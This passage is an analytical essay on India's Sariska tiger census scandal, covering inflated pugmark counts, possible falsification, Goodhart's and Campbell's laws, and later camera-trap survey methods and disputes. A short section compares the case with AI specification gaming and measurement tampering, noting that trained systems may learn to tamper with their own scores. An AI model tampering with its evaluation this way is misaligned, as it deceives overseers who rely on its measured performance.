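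Random error does not easily explain why Sariska's totals were so steady. The Task Force's illustrative margin of seven tigers either way corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.7. If the population had been constant from 1997 to 2003 and staff had made seven independent counts with errors of that size, the totals would have been as tightly bunched as the official ones only about one time in sixty. A shrinking population would have made this even less likely. The real margin is unknown, so this is a rough check. A steady series could also arise innocently, because matching prints was a matter of judgement and an officer who knew last year's total might drift towards it without meaning to.

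The direct evidence of falsification is weaker than the evidence that the totals were wrong. A guard who had worked at Sariska since 1981 told Down To Earth that colleagues made new pugmark impressions from old ones, and that the reserve's research officials had very little idea how to tell pugmarks apart. One villager said that officials recorded one tiger as five, and another said that they passed off an old leopard's print as a tiger's. The guard spoke anonymously, and the villagers were in a bitter dispute with the forest department.

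The Task Force heard informally that someone had raised the team's 2004 count from 12–14 tigers to 16–18 to avoid controversy. The field director asked for a recount in a letter, explaining that even 16–18 could cause controversy, given the earlier estimate. The chief wildlife warden did not pass this letter on to the Project Tiger directorate. In August he told the directorate that bad weather had damaged most of the impression pads, which may well be true, but he did not mention that the reserve had apparently lost a third of its tigers.

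The Task Force concluded that Sariska's published numbers were inflated at least in 2001, 2002 and 2004, and called this concrete evidence of manipulation. The inflation is hard to dispute, but for 2001 and 2002 the case for manipulation rests mainly on the gap between the totals and the likely population, and that gap cannot show whether anybody lied. The Task Force did not explain why it left out 2003, when the count looks at least as inflated.

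### Why nobody corrected the number

The people who protected the tigers also counted them. Four years before the scandal, Down To Earth's *Counting tigers* (2001) called this the most serious allegation against the census. Project Tiger's steering committee had decided in 1992 to involve independent experts, but some feared that untrained people would make the count even less reliable. In his census guidelines, Singh conceded that there was no foolproof way to expose enumerators who deliberately sent in false data.

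The central government was the main funder of tiger conservation, but it had no role in the census and little power to correct the states. Gopal told Down To Earth that the most he could do to a badly run reserve was stop its funds, which would hurt only the tigers. P. K. Sen, a former director of Project Tiger, thought that stopping the money would let states blame the centre for the programme's failure. There was therefore little risk in reporting a false number, and reporting a lower one could bring immediate trouble.

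Outside scientists might have provided a check, but they and officials disagreed about how freely they could work. Chundawat complained that researchers who got permission to enter reserves still faced endless hurdles, and that officials accused them of killing animals. Gopal replied that scientists had been given six or seven years in a reserve, and that this had not improved the parks.

Sariska's managers already had both the steady census totals and the falling number of tiger sightings by staff. Daniel had long suggested that range offices plot tiger sightings on maps and keep the maps up to date, but he wrote in 1993 that this was apparently too much trouble. Sariska's daily camp register was supposed to help verify the census, but staff neglected it, so a manager could dismiss the lack of sightings as bad record-keeping.

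It was also unclear who was responsible for what in the reserve's leadership after September 2003, when the state upgraded the post of field director and appointed someone new. The existing director, in office since July 1996, became an "officer-in-waiting" until February 2004. The new director reported fewer tigers at his first census, which Gopal had said a successor could not do, so the pressure could be resisted. But he asked for a recount and did not get one, and he left that September.

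The guard who remembered around ten tigers in 2004 also told Down To Earth that staff had warned their seniors of the sudden drop that year, and that nobody listened or investigated. He said this after the scandal broke and had an interest in blaming his superiors. If he was right, the guards knew roughly how many tigers were left while the reserve kept publishing a much higher number.

The false count also distorted the reserve's spending per tiger. Sariska had received 220 million rupees since 1978. The Task Force divided this by the 22 supposed tigers and got 10 million rupees each, against a national average of 2.37 million. It knew that 22 was a gross overestimate and wanted to show that even lavish spending had failed. With ten tigers the figure would be 22 million, and with four it would be 55 million. The national average is no more reliable, because it depends on the 2001–02 footprint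 census. Judging reserves by this measure would have rewarded overcounting, because each nonexistent tiger lowered Sariska's apparent spending per tiger.

### Does Goodhart's law fit?

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, choosing whichever measure had the steadiest relationship with incomes and inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most dramatically for the chosen measures. The economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited evidence.

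The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", as quoted in *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of open research. It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 paper *'Improving ratings'* was about audits of British universities.

Both versions of Goodhart's law apply to a measure that worked before anyone put pressure on it, and there is no evidence that Sariska's census did. In the late 1980s, the reserve's official figure was already about twice the director's own estimate. Critics had also found serious faults in the pugmark census that were unrelated to incentives.

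Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, fits Sariska better than Goodhart's law. It holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Unlike Goodhart's law, it does not require the indicator to have been good in the first place. The tiger count also distorted conservation at Sariska, because the false totals hid the decline while there was still time to act.

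The first-person account of Goodhart's law adds that authorities may tolerate manipulation so they can claim success. Daniel had accused India's governments of something similar.

Whether any of these laws explains the number depends on how it came to be wrong. Some of the error was probably honest, since people with no career at stake also counted too many tigers in the blind tests. A manager could also optimise a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the thing one cares about. For example, luring tigers onto the census routes with bait would produce a higher count from real prints without adding any tigers, but there is no sign that anyone at Sariska did this. Falsifying the report takes less effort, since someone only has to copy an old print or write 16 instead of 12. The evidence at Sariska points to a mixture of honest error and falsification, in proportions that nobody has established.

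#### Four variants

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and distinguishes four ways this can happen. At Sariska, the goal was living tigers and the proxy was the official count.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, so choosing the highest scores also favors those with large upward errors. Something like this could happen if managers asked for a recount only when the first total was low. But with the Task Force's illustrative margin of error, always keeping the higher of two honest counts would add only about one and a half tigers on average, far too few to explain an excess of 15 or more.

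*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy to extreme values, where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Sariska does not fit this definition because its official count stayed in its usual range while the true population collapsed.

In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. One form is metric manipulation, where the regulator sets the measure directly without changing anything else, like a teacher who alters grades. In 1994, for example, Project Tiger's authorities cut the national total by 750 without changing the number of living tigers.

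The closest match to Sariska is *adversarial* Goodhart, which involves someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. In their model, an incentive gives the agent a reason to raise the regulator's measure, alongside the agent's existing goals. The agent then finds another way to raise it, which can include manipulating the measure directly. A field director who wanted a quiet posting would fit this model if he kept the total up on paper, although the cobra breeders handed over real cobras and some of Sariska's tigers existed only in the records.

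Pressure on managers can explain why the official count stayed high as the tiger population fell, but not the decline itself. Poachers killed tigers for their skins and had no stake in the census.

#### Political populations

Conservation scientists have a more specific term, "political populations", for animals of this kind. *Political populations of large carnivores* (Darimont, Paquet and colleagues, 2018) defines them as populations "with ecological attributes constructed to serve political interests", but does not discuss Sariska. Its best example is Romania, where the government's estimates for brown bears, a lucrative trophy species, implied growth of up to 50 per cent a year, when the highest rate ever reported for the species was 8 per cent. The official figures for wolves and lynx, which were worth less to hunters, rarely implied impossible growth.

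The Romanian comparison helps separate bias from incompetence, because a government that was merely bad at counting should have made similar mistakes with all three species. Someone could try the same test at Sariska by checking whether the staff's leopard totals, which mattered less to their careers, were as inflated as their tiger totals. Even so, Darimont and colleagues accept that scrutiny will more often reveal unreliable population data than prove political interference.

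Gopalaswamy, Elliot and colleagues apply the idea to India's tigers in *How "science" can facilitate the politicization of charismatic megafauna counts* (2022). They note that two important reserves lost all their tigers while India was using the pugmark census to claim a national total of 3,642. They emphasise unreported uncertainty more than fraud. When nobody knows the true number, they argue, officials can choose the politically attractive one.

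Neither paper mentions Goodhart's law, but other conservation research does. Newton's 2011 paper *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss* warned that people tend to manipulate any measure that becomes an official indicator, according to Klain and Chan (2011), in *Review in Faculty of 1000*. Researchers have also argued that governments can meet the international target of protecting 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of sea by creating large reserves in places that nobody wanted to use, even if these do little for wildlife. That is a purer case of optimising a proxy than Sariska, because the reported area can be accurate.

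### The comparison with AI

AI researchers distinguish between two failures that resemble the ones above. In specification gaming, an AI system meets the literal terms of its objective without doing what its designers wanted. In measurement tampering, it changes the evidence or the instrument used to judge it. Sariska is closer to tampering, because staff allegedly copied old prints and changed a total rather than finding a way to satisfy the census with real prints.

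*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems optimised against an imperfect automated judge, uses "adversarial Goodhart" to describe a system actively manipulating its proxy. The researchers did not expect this in their experiments because the models of the time were too weak. They warned that their results might stop holding once systems could do it.

The analogy with AI systems that tamper with their own scores is loose. Training can adjust a system over many rounds towards whatever scores well, so it may learn to tamper without anyone intending it. Sariska's staff went through no such process. They knew what a tiger count was for, and some of them say they tried to warn their superiors. Much of the false total may also have come from carelessness rather than any effort to keep the number high.

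## Did the counting methods that followed close the gap?

When the Sariska scandal broke, the Project Tiger directorate and the WII already had a draft of the method that would replace the pugmark census. Project Tiger had been working on it since 2002. The Task Force held consultations on the draft in Delhi and Bangalore, and one of its members, the ecologist Madhav Gadgil, worked through the experts' objections. The Task Force then endorsed the method for the national survey due to start in November 2005.

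Unlike the old census, the new method did not depend on finding every tiger. Forest staff would look for signs of tigers everywhere, scientists would count tigers carefully in a few places, and a statistical model would relate the signs to the counts.

### The four phases

In Phase I, forest staff survey units of roughly 10 to 20 square kilometres. They record signs of tigers and other carnivores, how often they encounter hoofed prey, and the condition of the habitat. They do not try to tell one tiger's prints from another's.

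In Phase II, scientists combine the ground surveys with satellite images and other mapped data on the landscape. They use these to divide the tiger's range into areas with different conditions, such as plentiful prey or broken-up forest.

In Phase III, research teams use camera traps to estimate tiger density in sample areas of each kind. They also estimate prey density by distance sampling, which uses the distances at which observers see animals to estimate how many they miss. The teams then relate tiger density to the signs that staff found, and use that relationship to estimate tiger numbers from signs elsewhere. Statisticians call this step index calibration or double sampling.

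Phase IV is continuous monitoring of the main breeding populations in tiger reserves and other protected areas. Staff and researchers keep photographs of individual tigers, follow some by radio collar, and repeat the sign surveys every three months. This is the most important phase for a reserve like Sariska, because poachers can kill every tiger in a small reserve between two national surveys.

### How cameras reveal the tigers they miss

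Every tiger has a unique stripe pattern, so a clear photograph can identify it. Capture–recapture uses repeat photographs to estimate how many tigers never passed a camera.

Take a reserve with invented numbers. In the first round the cameras photograph 10 different tigers. In the second they photograph 12, of which 8 also appeared in the first round. Two-thirds of the second group were therefore already known, which suggests that the first round caught about two-thirds of all the tigers. If 10 is two-thirds of the population, the population is 15:

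N ≈ (10 × 12) / 8 = 15

The cameras recorded 14 different tigers, so the method estimates that they missed one. The pugmark census had no equivalent step.

This simple version assumes that no tigers enter, leave, are born or die between the rounds, and that all are equally likely to be photographed. If some tigers avoid the cameras, the same bolder ones turn up in both rounds and the estimate is too low. Identification errors can make it too high. If an analyst mistakes two of the eight repeat tigers for new ones, the number of repeats falls to six and the estimate rises from 15 to 20.

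Converting signs into tiger numbers carries a different risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a sample area has four tigers per 100 square kilometres and staff find two signs per kilometre walked. Staff in a distant forest find one sign per kilometre, so the model gives that forest two tigers per 100 square kilometres. But if they noticed half as large a share of the signs as staff in the sample area did, the true figure is four. The conversion works only if staff detect a similar share of the signs in both places, or if the estimate is corrected for the difference.

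Experts raised this problem in 2005. The designers replied that they were still studying the relation between signs and tigers in one central Indian landscape, and would estimate it separately for each of the others. They also argued that errors would make the totals too low, since teams might overlook signs but would not find them where there were no tigers. That is reasonable for a map of where tigers live, but not for tiger numbers calculated from signs. If staff in the sample areas overlook more signs than staff elsewhere, the calculation will assume too many tigers per sign and overestimate the number elsewhere. The argument also assumes that nobody invents signs, which Sariska had given reason to doubt.

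Other critics doubted that untrained and unmotivated staff would collect reliable data. The designers answered that trials at sites including Sariska had shown forest staff could do the work well with proper training.

### Who should do the counting?

At the Task Force's hearings, some people compared a tiger survey to a business audit and argued that an outside agency should carry it out, with no part for wildlife managers. The Task Force thought managers could still help as long as the process was open enough to prevent manipulation, and that taking part would improve their skills and those of their guards.

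This compromise depended on openness. The Task Force wanted the government to publish the data online in English and all Indian languages, except where security was clearly at stake, so that anyone could check them. It recommended a funded group of outside experts to oversee the survey from the start, and warned against making the WII solely responsible for the science. Keeping forest staff involved also made practical sense, since India did not have enough scientists to survey the tiger's whole range.

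The government made Project Tiger a statutory body, the National Tiger Conservation Authority (NTCA), and set up a Wildlife Crime Control Bureau to fight poaching and investigate smuggling. In *My unfinished agenda*, Sunita Narain (2026), who chaired the Task Force, credits both changes to its work. She also praises the WII scientists Y. V. Jhala and Qamar Qureshi for making the census rigorous and credible, so that India would not miss another crisis.

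The reform moved much of the analysis away from reserve managers, but it did not make the count independent of government. The NTCA and the WII run the national survey, and the NTCA is also responsible for the programme whose success the survey measures.

### From 1,411 to 3,682

The first survey under the new method produced an estimate of 1,411 tigers for 2006, compared with the old census figure of 3,642 only a few years earlier. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the old one came from the error-prone pugmark census, while the new one was based on a statistical model and left out the Sundarbans. Some of the gap of roughly 2,200 may be a real decline, since Sariska's tigers had certainly gone, but the size of that decline cannot be worked out from these totals.

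Researchers would have needed to run both methods in the same places at the same time to separate the causes. In 2005, the Wildlife Institute of India was doing this on a small scale at Ranthambhore, comparing pugmarks, camera traps and DNA from hair and droppings.

The later totals are easier to compare with each other, although the surveys changed too. The figures below for 2006 and 2018 come from Gopalaswamy and colleagues, and *Twisted tale of the tiger* (Qureshi, Gopal and Jhala, 2019) gives those for 2010 and 2014. The 2022 figure was still in use in July 2026, for example in Organiser's *India leads global tiger conservation with 3,682 tigers* (2026).

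| Survey | Estimated tigers | Range of one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,411 | 1,165–1,657 |
| 2010 | about 1,700 | |
| 2014 | 2,226 | 1,945–2,491 |
| 2018 | 2,967 | 2,603–3,346 |
| 2022 | 3,682 | |

From 2006 to 2022 the total grew by about 6 per cent a year, close to the rate that had made Karanth suspicious of the pugmark totals. As in the 1970s, part of the growth comes from surveying new areas. Qureshi and colleagues calculated that in the areas covered in both 2006 and 2010, the population grew by 17.6 per cent, or about 4 per cent a year.

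### Panna

The new method did not prevent another reserve from losing all its tigers. Panna, in the central state of Madhya Pradesh, had none left by 2009, according to The Week's *Can India's Panna Tiger Reserve success story be sustained?* (2026). Reintroduced tigers and their descendants have since raised the population to more than 100.

If Panna is one of the two reserves whose losses Gopalaswamy and colleagues link to the pugmark census, the old census is only partly to blame, because the first survey under the new method came three years before Panna lost its last tigers. A national survey every four years is too infrequent to protect a small population, since poachers wiped out Sariska's tigers in about three.

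Panna also had an independent scientist, R. S. Chundawat, who had studied its tigers. He told the Task Force in 2005 that India had no system for protecting independent research, and that reserve managers behaved like guards protecting jewels when they should have been more like librarians.

### The dispute over index calibration

In 2015 Gopalaswamy, Karanth and three colleagues published a mathematical critique of index calibration. Their model showed that the method loses most of its predictive power when detection rates vary, and Gopalaswamy said that even 10 per cent uncertainty in those rates was a severe problem. They also compared tiger densities with the frequency of droppings at eight Indian sites and found no useful relation. In the University of Oxford's *Flawed method puts tiger rise in doubt, study calls for new approach* (2015), Karanth said the team did not dispute that tigers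 had increased in many places. They objected that the method could not measure the change across regions or the whole country.

Qureshi and colleagues replied in 2019, and their strongest criticism concerned the eight sites. Calibration requires counting tigers and signs in the same place at the same time, but at three of the sites the two measurements were two to seven years apart. At Bandipur, for example, the tiger density dated from 1999 and the droppings from 2006. The original studies had collected droppings to learn what tigers ate, not to test calibration. These serious faults make the field evidence in the 2015 paper look weak.

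Qureshi and colleagues also accused the critics of confusing two probabilities. The first, *p*, is the chance that a survey finds any sign of tigers in an area where they live, and the second, *r*, is the chance of finding each individual sign. A team that finds one sign out of ten and a team that finds nine have both detected tigers, although the second team searched far better. Qureshi and colleagues said the critics had put *p* into their model where *r* belonged. The critics had also chosen a low estimate of *p*, 0.17, when other studies had reported 0.65 and 0.95.

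In their 2022 paper, Gopalaswamy and colleagues answered that the reply had missed a known mathematical link between detection and abundance. If there are *n* signs and a team has an independent chance *r* of noticing each, its chance of finding at least one is:

p = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With ten signs and *r* at 0.1, *p* is about 0.65. The two probabilities are different, as the officials' side said, but *p* still carries information about *r*. Much of the argument depends on which value of *p* is typical, and the formula does not determine that.

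#### How much did the national total depend on signs?

Qureshi and colleagues also argued that the 2015 critique addressed the wrong method, because by 2014 the national survey no longer relied on a simple conversion from signs. Camera traps had photographed 1,506 individual tigers, 68 per cent of the estimated total of 2,226. The survey used spatially explicit capture–recapture, which accounts for where each tiger was photographed, and combined signs with data on prey, habitat and human disturbance. Capture–recapture alone accounted for 1,722 tigers, so only about 500 came from extrapolation.

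This is a good defence of the 2014 total but a weaker one of the trend, because any claim about growth since 2006 depends on the 2006 figure. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledged that the 2006 and 2010 surveys used older statistical models because the newer techniques were not yet available.

The 2014 survey also made basic errors in identifying individual tigers from photographs, according to an Indian Express investigation by Mazoomdaar that Gopalaswamy and colleagues cite. Its headline said one in seven could be a "paper tiger". If that applied to all 1,506 photographed animals, about 1,290 would remain, nearly as many as the whole estimate for 2006. That would be embarrassing, but not a failure on the scale of Sariska's. The errors came to light because there were photographs to check.

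The critics also draw on tiger ecology. The surveys showed tigers occupying less land between 2006 and 2010 while their numbers rose, then spreading out again by 2014. Taken literally, this would mean that large numbers of tigers had moved from poor habitat into the core populations and then back out, which Gopalaswamy and colleagues consider implausible for a territorial animal. They point out that the reversal followed a 2011 letter in *Science* questioning the first half of the pattern, but the timing is not evidence that anyone adjusted the figures. Changes in where and how thoroughly teams searched could produce the same pattern, which would still be a problem for anyone using the totals to measure growth.

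#### The pledge to double

In 2010 India and 12 other countries promised to double their wild tigers by 2022. In July 2019 the prime minister announced that India had already done so, citing a rise from 1,411 tigers in 2006 to 2,967 in 2018. The Oslo biologist Nils Stenseth, one of the critics, worried that large investments in an unrealistic goal could put pressure on conservation agencies or bias their work (Røsjø 2019, *Indian authorities may have exaggerated claims of rising tiger numbers*, an article from Stenseth's university). The pressure that a reserve's field director once faced could now affect the national count.

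The choice of starting year made India's progress look faster. Measured from the 2010 estimate of about 1,700, India was only three-quarters of the way to doubling its tiger numbers in 2018, though the 2022 total exceeds the target from either starting year.

The published standard errors also cast doubt on the 2019 announcement that the population had doubled. If they are accurate, and the errors in the two estimates are independent and normally distributed, the rise from 2006 to 2018 is about three and a half standard errors, too large for chance to explain easily. But twice the 2006 estimate is 2,822, with a standard error of about 490, and the 2018 estimate is only 145 higher. Under the same assumptions, the chance that the population had doubled is roughly three in five. The critics think the true uncertainty is larger than the published figures, which would make even the increase less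 certain.

Røsjø reports that scientists and officials linked to the government urged the journal to withdraw the 2015 paper, and that the journal refused and invited a formal rebuttal. When the critics published another paper in 2019, the NTCA and the WII said they had rebutted it, but the critics say the rebuttal appeared only in the popular press. An independent reanalysis of the raw data would benefit both sides. Gopalaswamy has called for one, and the Task Force's plan for open data would have made it possible.

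Given current resources, Gopalaswamy and colleagues would stop estimating national totals. They recommend surveying the key populations intensively at least once a year and mapping where tigers live across the wider landscape. This has a lot in common with Phases I and IV of the official method. It would also help a reserve in Sariska's position more than a better national total would, because the loss of 25 tigers would fall within that total's margin of error.

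### Where the counts stand in 2026

The results of the latest national survey were still unpublished on 9 October 2026. *Karnataka's tiger count nears 700, up from 563* (Khanna, 2026) reports that fieldwork ran from November 2025 to May 2026 and that the data had gone to the ministry for final evaluation. Karnataka's chief wildlife official had already announced about 700 tigers in his state, 24 per cent more than in 2022.

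Officials have become more willing to report bad news about individual reserves. The 2018 survey detected no tigers in three of them. In August 2026, Basu's *Two-thirds of India’s 58 tiger reserves have either declining prey base* described an NTCA report that found zero or critically low tiger numbers in nine reserves. Experts told Basu that the government had created several reserves for appearances, without suitable habitat, so low numbers do not always mean that tigers were poached.

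Events that summer at Nagarjunasagar Srisailam, India's largest tiger reserve, looked more like Sariska. On 29 July the Andhra Pradesh politician Pawan Kalyan credited conservation work for the 68 tigers and 11 cubs recorded there in the new survey, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Pawan Kalyan* (2026). By early August the same newspaper had reported 22 tigers missing. The NTCA made an emergency inspection and criticised the reserve's protection in a letter dated 3 August, Deccan Chronicle reported, while the state denied that poachers might have taken the 22. Forest officials did say that somebody had shot one tiger and cut off its limbs, according to The New Indian Express's *Tiger shot & limbs severed* (2026). As in 2005, a newspaper report prompted the inspection, but this time the central authority criticised the reserve within days instead of insisting that the tigers were still there.

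Tiger reintroduction at Sariska began in 2008, and the reserve had 56 tigers by June 2026, according to *Bhupender Yadav inaugurates tiger reintroduction workshop* (ANI, 2026). *Sariska Tiger Reserve's Tiger Count Rises To 58* (Godha, 2026) reports that the count reached 58 in October, when a camera trap photographed the tigress ST-26 with two cubs. More than half of the 58 were cubs, so the reserve had fewer than 29 adults, not far from the number the old census had claimed.

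Local officials still supply the figure, but they now count known individuals. The tigress ST-26, for example, has a territory and a recorded mother, ST-14, so an outsider can ask where ST-26 is and when a camera last photographed her. In December the count fell to 57 after a young male died of injuries, apparently from a fight with another tiger. Godha's *Rajasthan* (2026) reports that staff still look for pugmarks every day. If they don't see a tiger's prints for a day or two, the reserve sends a team to find it.
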